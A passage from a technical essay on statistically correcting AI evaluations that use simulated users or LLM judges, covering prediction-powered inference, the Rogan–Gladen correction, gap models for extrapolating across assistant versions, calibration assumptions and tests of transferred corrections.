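A correlation of 0.42 raises the effective sample size by about 21%, but a correlation of 0.21 raises it by less than 5%. So sharing a conversation does not guarantee a higher correlation than Dou and colleagues found for separate conversations, though the tasks and rating scales differed too much for a direct comparison.

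Disagreement between people also limits what a judge can add. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, worked this out for automatic scores of summaries and answers, mostly older measures such as word overlap with a reference text. They divided the variance of human ratings into two parts, real differences between answers and disagreement between raters on the same answer. If γ is the second part divided by the first, the effective sample size is the actual one multiplied by

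(1 + γ) / (1 − r² + γ)

where r is the correlation between the automatic score and the average rating that many people would give. For several of their rating questions γ was close to 1. Even a perfect automatic score (r = 1) could then only double the effective sample size. In practice the savings in human judgements were 7–13%. A clearer task for the raters helped more than one might expect. When people edited a summary until it was acceptable, and the researchers measured how much they had changed, the rater variance was about a third of what it was with a rating scale.

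A judge that rates real conversations is useful only if the company has many real conversations that people have not rated, such as customer logs. If the company has to recruit someone for every conversation, it can also ask that person for a rating at little extra cost, which leaves no unrated conversations for the judge. Having people rate simulated conversations would correct errors in the ratings, but not errors in how the simulated user behaves.

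### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Yes-or-no results also allow an older correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It relies on two rates from the shared tasks. The sensitivity is the share of real successes that the simulator also records as successes, and the specificity is the share of real failures that it also records as failures. The simulated success rate on all tasks is a mixture of correctly recorded successes and failures recorded as successes:

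simulated rate = sensitivity × real rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − real rate)

Solving for the real rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

real rate = (simulated rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect simulator. It is 0 for a simulator that records success equally often whether people succeed or fail, and which therefore gives no information about the real rate.

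In the table of 200 shared tasks above, the sensitivity is 134/140, or 95.7%, and the specificity is 26/60, or 43.3%, so Youden's index is 0.39. With a simulated rate of 82% on all tasks, the formula gives (0.82 + 0.433 − 1)/0.39, or about 65%. From the same data, the difference estimator gave 68% and the tuned version gave 68.8%.

The results differ because dividing by 0.39 magnifies every change in the simulated rate about 2.6 times. The shared tasks had a simulated rate of 84%, so the 2-point drop to 82% lowers the estimate by about 5 points. If the index were 0.1, the same drop would lower it by 20 points. The division also magnifies errors in the sensitivity and specificity, and the specificity was estimated from only 60 conversations. When sensitivity and specificity add up to almost 1, the estimate can easily fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

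Chen and colleagues prove that the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a higher large-sample variance than even the untuned difference estimator, unless the automatic ratings are perfect. They also compared the methods on real data from judges. People had chosen between answers from Claude Opus 4 and one of three other models, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair, and a random tenth of these choices was used to correct the judges. The judges' sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46. The tuned estimate gave 90% confidence intervals 27 to 30 points wide on average, while Rogan–Gladen gave intervals of 76 to 96 points, too wide to rule out much.

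One advantage of the Rogan–Gladen formula is that the shared tasks need only have the same sensitivity and specificity as the full set, not the same success rate. If the company deliberately included extra tasks on which people fail, the formula could still work, while the simple difference estimator would be biased. But when real and simulated users have separate conversations, sensitivity and specificity usually depend on the mix of tasks. A real user's failure on an easy task is often an accident that the simulated user avoids, but when a real user fails on a hard task, the simulated user is more likely to fail too.

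Sensitivity and specificity also help diagnose how the simulated user differs from real people. A specificity of 43% means that the simulated user succeeds on more than half the tasks where people fail, which the average gap does not reveal. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same kind of error rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a fixed limit. They estimate a judge's error rates from a small set of human labels and make the test stricter to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. When a model's failure rate is below the limit, their test is less likely than PPI to detect it, but they accept this because the error rates show how the judge goes wrong.

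### Small samples

Estimating λ from the data adds little error with 200 real conversations, but with 20 it can make the result less precise than the human mean alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that their intervals always improve on those from human data alone, but their proof applies only to large samples. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, the tuned estimate has a lower variance than the human mean only when the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2). That threshold is 0.24 for 20 conversations and 0.07 for 200. For yes-or-no results, it is only a rule of thumb.

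The confidence interval is a more serious problem. The usual calculation picks the λ that gives the smallest estimated variance in the sample, then treats that λ as if it had been known in advance. Mani and colleagues show that the resulting interval is always narrower than the one from human data alone, even when the estimate is less precise. They tested this on predictions from AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values. With 20 true measurements, the intervals contained the right answer only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the true measurements alone.

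They analyse cross-fitting as a remedy. The company splits the shared tasks in half, estimates λ on one half and applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This removes the bias from using the same data twice, but leaves less data for each estimate of λ. The correlation now has to exceed 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.35 with 20 conversations. The document-writing correlation of 0.33 would fall just short. A company that already has a pilot study can take λ from that instead and use all the new conversations for the estimate.

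Success rates near 100% cause a further problem that tuning cannot fix. If the assistant's true success rate is 95%, there is a 36% chance that all 20 conversations in a sample of 20 real ones will succeed. The sample then shows no variation, the estimated λ is zero, and the usual formula gives 100% with no margin of error. In that case, an exact binomial interval for the human data alone is safer.

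### Several conversations per person

The calculations so far assume one conversation per person. Researchers often collect more, because recruiting and instructing people takes time. In the study by Dou and colleagues, participants averaged eight or nine conversations each. A patient, precise participant tends to do well in all of them, so another conversation with the same person adds less information than one with a new person would.

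If each person holds m conversations, and one person's results correlate at r after adjusting for the tasks, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)r. If the 200 conversations at level 4 came from 50 people with four each, and r is 0.1, the factor is 1.3. The effective sample size falls from 267 to about 205, which removes nearly all the benefit of the simulator. Ignoring the repeated conversations would wrongly leave the effective sample size at 267.

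Resampling is the most direct way to get a reliable interval. *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) describes how to do this for both PPI and its tuned version. The method draws many new samples from the data with replacement, recalculates the estimate for each, and uses the spread of the results as the interval. To allow for repeated participants, the company should draw people, each with all their conversations, rather than individual conversations. With fewer than about 20 people, even this is unreliable, and it is better to recruit more people for fewer conversations each.

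### Using the same data to train and correct

Measuring the gap on the conversations used to fine-tune the simulator would leave part of the error uncorrected. Suppose the fine-tuned simulator's results are 3 points too high on its training tasks and 9 points too high on new ones. A correction measured on the training tasks would subtract only 3 points, so results on new tasks would still be 6 points too high, and the confidence interval would not show this remaining error.

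Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, studied how best to divide human data between fine-tuning and correction. They had four fairly small language models simulate respondents to three questions from American surveys, on diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. They then corrected the averages with answers from 100 people.

| Method | Average error | Change in effective sample size |
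|---|---|---|
| No correction | 35–86% | not applicable |
| Difference estimator (λ = 1) | 7–19% | −32% to −43% |
| Tuned λ | 3–5% | +1% to +7% |

The ranges cover four ways of producing the simulated answers, each averaged over the three questions. With λ = 1, the 100 human answers were worth only 57 to 68, because the simulated answers followed the real ones poorly. The tuned weights were small, averaging 0.05 to 0.3 depending on the question. The largest gain was 14%, on the diet question. Krsteski and colleagues call the error in the table "bias", but it is the absolute distance from the true figure, so it also includes chance error. That is probably why it does not reach zero after a correction that is unbiased in theory.

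Most of the benefit therefore came from removing a large error, which 100 human answers alone would also have avoided. The corrected result was only slightly more precise than those answers. Wei and Zhu found similarly small gains with 83 questions from two large American surveys. Conventional statistical predictions raised the effective sample size by about 7–12%, and predictions from language models raised it by less.

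Krsteski and colleagues then divided 1,000 human answers on the diet question between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest when they used 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction. Larger shares for fine-tuning gave slightly more precision but more error, and the effective sample size grew by at most around 1–2%. The best split may differ for conversations, where fine-tuning has more behaviour to change.

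A company that wants to fine-tune can rotate its real conversations between fine-tuning and measurement instead of splitting them permanently. Mozer points to a method called Cross-PPI. For a simulator, this would mean dividing the conversations into, for example, five parts, fine-tuning on four and measuring the gap on the fifth, then repeating until each part has been used once for measurement. Every conversation is then used for both purposes, but never for both with the same version of the simulator. The company has to fine-tune five times and run all the simulated tasks with each version.

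A corrected average can also hide errors for particular groups. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to a fine-tuned model's answers on diet, the error fell for six of the seven groups they checked but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. Correcting a success rate for one group therefore requires measuring the gap within that group, which means a smaller n and a wider interval.

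## Estimating levels that have no real-user data

At a target level, the company has only the simulated result, and more simulation can't show how far that is from the real one. Version 5 of the support assistant succeeds with 88% of simulated users, but its real success rate could be 85%, a gap of 3 points, or 70%, a gap of 18. Another million simulated conversations would make the 88% more precise but wouldn't show which real rate is correct. The company has to assume something about how the gap changes between levels. The gaps measured at the anchor levels only narrow down which assumptions are reasonable.

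*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng et al., 2026) shows the same problem with LLM judges. Many judges prefer elaborate answers, and a common remedy is to estimate this preference from the judge's own comparisons and subtract it. The usual statistical model gives each answer a quality score and adds a bonus if the answer is elaborate. But moving part of the bonus into the quality scores of all the elaborate answers leaves every predicted comparison unchanged, so nobody can tell from the comparisons how much of a high score is quality. In 48 sets of real judge comparisons, every split between quality and bonus fitted equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help.

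The software still reports a single "debiased" score because it assumes that elaborate answers are no better than plain ones on average. The correction improved the ranking on a benchmark of deceptively attractive answers but worsened it on two others, SummEval and Nectar, where better answers also tended to be longer. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the correction against a few trusted labels, or showing the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate version. With a simulated user, such a pair would show how it reacts to style, but the company would still need to test real people to find out whether they react the same way.

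### Five gap models

The calculations below use the success rates in the original table. At level 0, simulated users succeeded 50% of the time and real users 46%. At level 4, the rates were 82% and 70%.

The simplest gap model is a constant:

b(c) = a

The estimate of a is 8 points, the average of the measured gaps. A company with one anchor level has little choice but to make an assumption like this constant gap. With two, it can check the assumption, and here the estimate is off by 4 points at both anchor levels.

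A second model lets the gap change by the same amount with each step in capability:

b(c) = a + d × c

The gap grew by 8 points over four levels, so a is 4 and d is 2. At level 5 the estimated gap is 14 points and the estimated real rate is 74%.

The company can also leave capability out and predict the real result directly from the simulated one:

H(c) = α + β × S(c)

Between the anchor levels, the simulated rate rose by 32 points and the real rate by 24, so each simulated point corresponds to 0.75 real points. The estimated real rate is then H = 8.5 + 0.75 × S, where S is the simulated rate, which gives 74.5% at level 5. Under this model, the gap between the two rates grows with the simulated success rate instead of with the level number.

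Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the same straight-line formula on scores for single answers. The test used an artificial judge with a known, curved distortion and GPT-4's scores in place of human scores, so it illustrates the mathematics but provides little evidence about people. The line removed almost all of the average error of 0.71 points on a five-point scale, even when Morandi fitted it to only 100 pairs of scores. With 1,500 pairs, it still missed individual scores by 0.36 points on average, while a flexible curve missed by 0.32. More data makes the fitted line more precise but doesn't remove the error caused by using a straight line to correct a curved distortion.

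None of these models takes into account that success rates stop at 100%. If simulated users always succeeded, the constant gap would still put real success at 92%. One way to deal with the limit is to measure the gap in log-odds. The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. The fourth model makes the gap linear on this scale:

log-odds of S(c) − log-odds of H(c) = a + d × c

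The gap in log-odds is 0.16 at level 0 and 0.67 at level 4, so it grows by about 0.127 per level and reaches 0.80 at level 5. The simulated rate of 88% has log-odds of 1.99. Subtracting 0.80 leaves about 1.20, which converts back to 76.8%. The gap is then 11.2 percentage points, slightly less than at level 4, because a given difference in log-odds covers fewer points as rates approach 100%.

The fifth model does not fix the shape of the gap in advance. Kennedy and O'Hagan write reality as a multiple of the simulator's output plus a correction that varies with the conditions. For capability levels this becomes

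H(c) = ρ × S(c) + δ(c)

where ρ is a constant multiplier and δ is an unknown smooth function. If ρ is 1, δ is the gap with its sign reversed, so a constant δ gives the constant-gap model and a straight-line δ gives the linear one. If ρ can take other values and δ is constant, the formula is the straight line between real and simulated results.

Kennedy and O'Hagan describe δ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. Under a common version, the correlation between the values of δ at levels c and c′ is

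exp(−(c − c′)² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale, ℓ, sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Suppose the company fixes ρ at 1 and assumes that the gap varies smoothly around an average of 8 points. The estimate at level 5 is then 76.1% with a length scale of two levels and 74.8% with a length scale of four. Both curves pass exactly through the two measured gaps, so the anchor data give no reason to prefer either.

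A Gaussian process is more useful with more measurements. Kennedy and O'Hagan tried theirs on radioactive fallout from a 1993 accident at the Tomsk-7 chemical plant in Russia, fitting it to between 10 and 25 of the 695 measurements and predicting most of the rest. If a company has only two or three anchor levels, its estimates would mostly depend on the length scale it chose. It also can't estimate both ρ and a sloping δ from two levels, since many combinations of them would fit the measurements perfectly.

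In engineering, researchers often adjust the simulator's settings while they estimate the correction. The textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* warns that bad settings and a bad correction can then compensate for each other and fit the data well. A company that keeps its simulator frozen at least avoids this problem.

### Why extrapolation depends more on the model

The table shows the estimated real success rate under the first four models. Simulated users have not yet tried level 6, so the estimates in that column are based on an assumed simulated success rate of 94%.

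| Gap model | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gap | 58% | 66% | 80% | 86% |
| Gap linear in capability | 58% | 64% | 74% | 78% |
| Real result linear in simulated result | 58% | 64% | 74.5% | 79% |
| Gap linear in log-odds | 56.2% | 62.3% | 76.8% | 86.2% |

The estimates differ by less than 2 points at level 2, almost 4 at level 3 and 6 at level 5. Some of the agreement at level 2 is luck, because that level lies exactly halfway between the anchor levels in both capability and simulated success. Much of the disagreement comes from the constant-gap model, which the company could reject because it misses both anchors. The other three models fit both anchors perfectly, and their estimates differ by less than 2 points at level 3, 3 at level 5 and 8 at level 6.

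If the gap only grows from one anchor level to the other, the gaps measured at those two levels limit how wrong a model can be between them. Above level 4, the gap could keep growing, stop growing or close.

Interpolation also assumes that the gap changes steadily between the measured levels. If the gap rose to 20 points at level 2 and fell back to 12 by level 4, studies at levels 0 and 4 would miss the peak. Such a pattern may have appeared for correct answers in Dou and colleagues' comparison of seven assistants, although the margins of error were large. A third anchor level near the middle would give the company a chance to detect a peak like this.

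Engineers have met the same difficulty with models of physical systems. In *Learning about Physical Parameters*, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied an invented machine that turns effort into work. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) describes the example in detail. Without friction, the machine would produce 0.65 units of work per unit of effort, but friction takes a growing share, so an effort of x actually produces 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). The simulator leaves out friction and assumes that output rises in a straight line with effort. The researchers gave it noisy observations from efforts between 0 and 4, then predicted the output at 1.5, inside that range, and at 6, outside it.

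Without a correction for friction, the best-fitting line has a slope of about 0.565 when data are unlimited. At an effort of 6, it predicts 3.4 units of work, but the true figure is 3.0. Collecting more data within the measured range narrows the uncertainty around this prediction without correcting the error.

Adding a Gaussian-process correction made predictions inside the range accurate, and more data improved them. At an effort of 6, more data did not help, because all of it came from efforts below 4. The prediction there was still acceptable, but predictions further out were worse. O'Hagan warns that even wide intervals may be too narrow. Far from the data, this kind of correction returns to its assumed average (zero in the machine study). In the support example, the estimated gap would drift back towards 8 points, even though the measured gap had been growing and was 12 at the last measurement.

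Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan found that they could recover the machine's true efficiency only with realistic prior knowledge of the error. O'Hagan suggested building into the model the knowledge that the error is zero at zero effort and increasingly negative after that, and expected this to improve extrapolation as well. For an assistant, similar knowledge might come from reading the failed conversations. If people at both anchor levels fail mostly because they misread their instructions, and version 5 doesn't address that, the company has some reason to expect the gap to persist. If version 5 asks people to confirm each step, the gap may well shrink.

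### What has to stay the same

If the gap model uses capability, a transferred correction also depends on the capability scale. The linear model assumes that each step on the scale changes the gap by the same amount. If a benchmark showed that the step from version 4 to version 5 was twice as large as the earlier ones, the estimated gap at level 5 would be 16 points instead of 14, and the estimated real rate would be 72%. A benchmark does not guarantee even steps either, as the *ChatBench* results showed. Predicting real results from simulated ones needs no separate scale, but it stops working when simulated success levels off. Two versions that both succeed with 99% of simulated users would get the same estimate even if real users found one much better.

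The tasks and the users also have to stay the same. Morandi states this as two assumptions for judges. The pairing assumption is that the answers scored by both the judge and human raters come from the same mix as the answers the developer later wants to correct. The stationarity assumption is that neither the judge nor the human raters change in the meantime. People can change even if the company recruits in the same way every time. If a year passes between the studies at levels 0 and 4, participants may have become more skilled at using assistants or harder to please, and the company would wrongly attribute the effect on the gap to capability. Testing an old version again alongside a new one, with people recruited at the same time, would separate the effect of changes in users from the effect of capability.

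The simulated user, including its sampling settings, also has to stay the same. If the provider withdraws the model behind it, the company has to run the replacement at both the anchor and target levels. It can keep its real-user results, because people never interacted with the simulator.

The hardest condition to guarantee is that the new assistant has no new behavior that affects people and simulated users differently. For example, an assistant that starts catching its users' mistakes would help people more than simulated users. If version 5 asks six careful questions before it acts, a simulated user would answer all six, but some people would give up. Either change could come with a higher benchmark score, and neither would show in the gaps at levels 0 and 4.

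### Surrogacy and comparability

In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) turn these conditions into two formal assumptions. They ask when simulated respondents can replace people in A/B tests, which randomly assign people to one of two versions of a product and compare the results. They borrow from medicine, where researchers sometimes measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure, instead of waiting for the outcome they care about, such as heart attacks. Here the simulated result is the surrogate and the human result is the outcome.

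The method uses past human data to learn a calibration function, which gives the average human result for each simulated result and type of user, and then applies it to new simulated results. The support company could do the same with its shared tasks at level 4. People succeeded on 79.8% of those tasks when the simulated user succeeded and 18.8% when it failed. At level 5 the simulated user succeeds 88% of the time, so the calibrated estimate is 0.88 × 79.8% + 0.12 × 18.8%, or about 72%.

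Surrogacy means that once the simulated result and the user's characteristics are known, the product version gives no further information about the human result. In the support example, people must have the same 79.8% chance of success with every version on tasks where the simulated user succeeds. An assistant that starts catching people's mistakes violates surrogacy, because it raises their chance of success without changing the simulated result.

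Comparability means that the same calibration function holds in the human study and in the setting where the company has only simulated data. It also requires overlap, meaning that every combination of simulated result and user type in that setting also occurs in the human study. Comparability does not hold, for example, if the company estimates the function from experienced customers and applies it to new customers who have the same simulated results but fail more often.

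If both assumptions hold, calibration can work even when simulated results don't resemble human ones. In an artificial dataset that satisfied both, the simulated respondents showed an effect of 0.75 where the true human effect was 0.30, and calibration recovered the 0.30 almost exactly. Persson and colleagues then added an effect on people that was not reflected in the simulated result, and the calibrated estimate missed about 40% of it.

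The company can partly test surrogacy when it has human results for several versions. It fits the calibration function on some of the data and checks, for each version, whether the average prediction matches the average human result in the remaining data. The rates from level 4 predict 49% success at level 0, where people achieved 46%. With 200 conversations, a difference of 3 points could easily be due to chance, so the result doesn't count against surrogacy.

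Passing this test would not show that surrogacy holds for a version that no person has tried, because a test on old versions can't detect an effect that only a new version has. Persson and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in which calibration is supposed to work for two old treatments and fail for a new one. The illustration is not very clear, because the estimate was off by nearly as much for the old comparison (0.12) as for the new one (0.14). They conclude that A/B tests on language models are "correct only by assumption", while tests on people are correct by design.

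They also derive a limit on the error that poor overlap can cause. For success rates, if a tenth of the distribution fails to overlap in each of the two groups, the calibrated difference between them could be wrong by up to 40 percentage points. Actual errors are usually much smaller. In their artificial data, the limit was always at least eight times the error. The limit is too loose to be a useful guarantee for most decisions, but a company can use the underlying measure of overlap as a warning.

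Random variation in the simulated results causes a different error, making the calibration function too flat. With only one simulated conversation per task, this variation weakens the apparent relationship between simulated and human results. In a deliberately noisy example with a true effect of 0.30, Persson and colleagues estimated 0.02 from one simulated response per person and 0.28 from the average of 200. The same error may partly explain why the support company's calibration function predicts an improvement of 19.5 points between levels 0 and 4, when the improvement for real users was 24. Averaging several simulated conversations per task and fitting the function to the averages could recover some of the difference. Most real applications should need far fewer than 200, and Persson and colleagues suggest 5 to 10.

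### Placing a new model on a human scale with ANCHOR

*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called ANCHOR to estimate where a new language model would rank in people's preferences before people have compared it with other models. (This is a different group from the τ-bench researchers.) The paper has human and judge comparisons among older models, but only judge comparisons for the new one, so ANCHOR applies a correction transferred from the older models. The evidence concerns judges of finished answers, and nobody has yet applied ANCHOR to simulated users.

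The method gives each model i a human-preference score, θ_i. The probability that a person prefers an answer from model i to one from model j is

σ(θ_i − θ_j)

where σ converts log-odds into a probability. For a judge that compares the new model with model j, the probability that it prefers the new one is

σ[k × (θ_new − θ_j) + h(x_new, x_j)]

The sensitivity, k, measures how strongly the judge responds to differences that people care about. The function h is the judge's bias, which depends on features x of the two answers, such as their length and formatting. Every judge has its own k and h, and ANCHOR assumes that both stay the same for the new model.

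Suppose a judge prefers the new model to an older one in 70% of comparisons, which is 0.85 in log-odds. If the new model's longer answers account for 0.30 of that 0.85, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.8, the difference in human scores is (0.85 − 0.30)/0.8, or about 0.68. People would then prefer the new model about 66% of the time.

ANCHOR first estimates the older models' scores from human comparisons. Holding those scores fixed, it estimates each judge's sensitivity and bias from the judge's comparisons between older models. It then finds the score for the new model that best fits the judges' verdicts on it. A final adjustment uses the prediction errors from all three sets of comparisons to reduce the effect of mistakes in the earlier steps. The human comparisons let ANCHOR separate quality from bias. Without them, it would face the problem that Xu and colleagues describe. The separation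 also requires that quality and features don't always go together among the older models. If every better model also wrote longer answers by a matching amount, it would be impossible to tell from the data whether the judge was responding to quality or length.

In this method, the gap depends on the features of the answers rather than on the model's capability, so ANCHOR's overlap condition applies to features. Any combination of features that occurs in comparisons with the new model must also occur in comparisons between older models, and its frequency in the new comparisons can be at most a fixed multiple of its frequency in the older ones. If the new model writes answers twice as long as any earlier model's, the method can only guess the judge's bias at that length.

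A new model can satisfy the condition even if its score falls outside the range of the older ones. If it is better than all of them, though, its estimate relies on the judge being as sensitive to differences at the top of the scale as it was lower down. ANCHOR also assumes that the judge has no bias towards a particular model beyond what the recorded features capture. If a judge rates the new model's tone more highly than people do, and none of the features describes tone, the method will count the difference as quality. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that leaving out a preference for length could misplace new models even when the overall order looked good.

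The researchers tested ANCHOR on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The data covered 20 models and included 23,284 comparisons by humans and about 188,000 by ten judges. They hid the human comparisons for one model at a time, estimated its score from the judge comparisons, and checked the estimate against a score based on all the human data.

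| | ANCHOR | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the score (root mean square) | 0.182 | 0.287 |
| Average error in rank | 0.55 places | 0.85 places |

Among the competing methods, simply pooling human and judge comparisons estimated scores best, and an adaptation of prediction-powered ranking, an earlier method that also combines the two, estimated ranks best. For two equally good models, an error of 0.182 would change the estimated split of human preferences from even to roughly 55 to 45, so the estimates can separate clearly different models but not models of similar quality.

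The stated uncertainty was less reliable. ANCHOR's 95% intervals contained the human-based score for 14 of the 20 models, when about 19 would be expected. The pooled method's intervals were twice as wide and contained the score for 15. Part of the shortfall may arise because the human-based scores are also estimates, and the intervals leave out their uncertainty. The test also provides little evidence about extrapolation, because only the best and the worst models lay outside the range of the other 19.

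More judge comparisons can't remove all the uncertainty. If all the human scores were twice as far apart and every judge were half as sensitive, the judges would make the same choices, so only human comparisons can show how large the differences in score are. In a simulation with 1,000 human comparisons, increasing the number of judge comparisons from 1,000 to 16,000 substantially reduced the part of the variance that came from judges but hardly changed the part that came from people.

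The exception is a comparison between two models with equal scores, because stretching or shrinking the scale leaves a difference of zero unchanged. If ANCHOR's assumptions hold, more judge comparisons can therefore keep improving predictions of which of two closely matched models people would prefer. To measure a large difference more precisely, the developer eventually needs more comparisons by people, though these can be between older models.

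## What tests of transferred corrections have found

Researchers can test a transferred correction by estimating it in one setting and applying it in another where they already know the right answer. No published test of this kind seems to compare simulated with real users across capability levels. In the closest tests, corrections removed a good part of the error in simulated survey answers and in predicted click rates for headlines, but made judges' comparisons between AI systems much worse.

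### Survey answers in other countries

Zerhoudi had six language models answer 60 questions from international opinion surveys as if they were people from each of 12 countries, then averaged the models' results and compared them with the real survey results. He measured the average error for each answer option in seven of the countries and subtracted it from the simulated results for the other five. This reduced the mean error in those five from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points.

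As a check, Zerhoudi also corrected each question with the errors measured on a different question. The error rose to 24.6 points, so the improvement depended on using each question's own correction.

About 58% of the variance in the errors was common to all six models. The rest was specific to single models and cancelled out in the average. The correction worked because 65% of the common variance was the same in every country, and only that part can carry over from one country to another. Removing it completely would leave 35% of the common variance, and so about 59% of the typical error (the square root of 0.35). The measured error fell to 66% of its original size, close to this 59%.

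Data from the seven countries also predicted which questions would benefit most from the correction. Zerhoudi sorted the questions into thirds by how much of their error was constant across those countries. In the lowest third, the constant share averaged 26%, and the correction reduced the error in the other five countries by 1.9 points. In the highest third, the share was 86% and the reduction was 12.3 points. A company could run a similar check on its tasks, but it would need several anchor levels to identify the tasks with a stable gap.

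Running several simulators cannot replace this check, because if they all share the same error, their results will agree and look accurate.

The corrected results were still off by 13 points on average, too large an error for most decisions between versions. The test was also easier than predicting results for a new assistant, because a new version often falls outside the range of earlier ones, while the five test countries were not systematically further from the other seven than those seven were from each other. Zerhoudi says that interactive tasks need separate evidence.

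### Click rates for headlines

Persson and colleagues tested their calibration method on headline experiments by the news site Upworthy. Between 2013 and 2015, the site showed visitors randomly chosen headlines for the same article and recorded how many clicked. The researchers used 417 experiments in which one headline was a question and the other was not. For each headline, they asked GPT-4o mini ten times to predict a typical visitor's click rate and averaged the answers. The model was a kind of simulated respondent, though it forecast a group's behaviour instead of playing one person.

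Phrasing a headline as a question lowered the click rate among real visitors by 0.116 percentage points. For the calibrated estimates in the table, the researchers fitted models of the relation between predicted and real click rates on four-fifths of the experiments and applied them to the remaining fifth. They repeated this with a different fifth each time until every experiment had been in the test set.

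| Method | Estimated effect (points) | Share of the real effect | Distance from the real effect (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% | 2.3 |
| Boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% | 1.4 |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% | 1.2 |

Boosted trees and random forests can follow a curved relation. Persson and colleagues conclude that these methods closed the gap, meaning that the remaining difference could be due to chance, but the best estimate still misses about a third of the effect.

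A second test used a calibration fitted to the earliest 80% of the question experiments to predict the average click rate in the latest 20%. The linear version missed by 0.20 points, or 3.8 standard errors, while both flexible versions came within 1.6 standard errors. These errors are in the predicted click rate and don't show how well the calibration predicts the effect of asking a question, because an equal error for both headlines would cancel out of that effect.

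Persson and colleagues work at Spotify, whose plain-language account of their study, *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, calls the Upworthy data a near-ideal case. The treatments are short, similar texts, the outcome is a click, and language models were trained on a lot of text about what makes headlines engaging. A new layout or pricing scheme would be much harder to predict. The researchers also had hundreds of experiments of one type to learn from, whereas a company would have only a few anchor levels.

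### Successive versions of a coding agent

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports the test that most resembles a series of product versions, but with judges instead of simulated users. The data came from 35 public entries to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an AI agent fixes real software faults and automatic tests check each fix. All 35 used the same simple agent program, mini-SWE-agent, mostly with different language models. For 250 tasks, three judges read the fault report and the proposed fix, then decided whether the fix worked without running the code.

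The judges were lenient. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the failed fixes, and the other two judges accepted about 66%. The rates also varied widely between agents, with GPT-6 Sol accepting 2% of one agent's failed fixes and 69% of another's.

The judges accepted a larger share of failed fixes from more capable agents, even when Li compared failures on the same tasks. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the rate at which judges accepted its failed fixes averaged 0.82 across the judges. They accepted failed fixes from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the worse half. They also accepted more of the better agents' working fixes, but by a smaller margin, so they became worse at telling success from failure as the agents improved. In a follow-up on the same tasks with eight versions of another coding agent, OpenHands,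 the correlation was 0.94.

This result is observational, and the entries differ in their models, settings and dates, so it can't show that greater capability caused the judges' mistakes. The automatic tests are also imperfect, so some fixes that failed them may be correct. Li had another language model, GPT-5.5, review a sample alongside the maintainers' own fixes. It disputed the test result for 23% of the failed fixes that most judges had accepted, but no more often for capable agents than for weak ones. Wrong labels therefore probably don't explain the pattern, though no person has yet checked the sample.

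Li then measured a judge's error rates on the old version in each of 20 pairs of successive versions, and used them to correct the new version's score with the Rogan–Gladen formula. The judges' estimates of the improvement from old to new were wrong by an average of 3.8 points without correction and 19.5 points with the transferred correction. The correction made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 cases.

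### Why the correction made comparisons worse

A short derivation shows where the extra error comes from. Let s be the judge's sensitivity and f its false-acceptance rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. Youden's index is then J = s − f. The subscript 0 marks the old version and 1 the new one. The new version's judged success rate is

S₁ = s₁H₁ + f₁(1 − H₁)

The transferred correction uses the old version's error rates:

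estimated H₁ = (S₁ − f₀) / J₀

If the error rates had stayed the same, S₁ would equal f₀ + J₀H₁, and the formula would return the real rate exactly. Changes in the error rates add an amount δ to the judged rate:

δ = (s₁ − s₀)H₁ + (f₁ − f₀)(1 − H₁)

So S₁ = f₀ + J₀H₁ + δ, and putting this into the correction gives

estimated H₁ = H₁ + δ/J₀

The error in the transferred estimate is therefore the change in judge error divided by Youden's index.

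The algebra is the same for simulated users. On the support company's 200 shared tasks at level 4, simulated users succeeded 84% of the time and people 70%. The sensitivity was 95.7%, the false-acceptance rate 56.7% and Youden's index 0.39. Suppose that with version 5, people would succeed on 75% of these tasks, the sensitivity stays the same, and simulated users succeed on 65% of the tasks where people fail. The simulated users' overall success rate is then 88%. This makes δ about 2.1 points, and dividing by 0.39 gives an error of 5.3 points in the corrected rate. The company would estimate a real success rate of about 80%, an improvement of 10 points, when people's success rate would have risen by only 5.

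The uncorrected simulation shows an improvement of 4 points, from 84% to 88%, which is close to the true 5 points because two errors offset each other. With constant error rates, the simulation would show only 0.39 × 5, or about 2 points, but the rise in false acceptance adds another 2. The transferred correction undoes the shrinkage but also magnifies the points added by false acceptance.

Subtracting the old gap avoids the magnification. Both corrections have the form

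estimated H₁ = H₀ + λ(S₁ − S₀)

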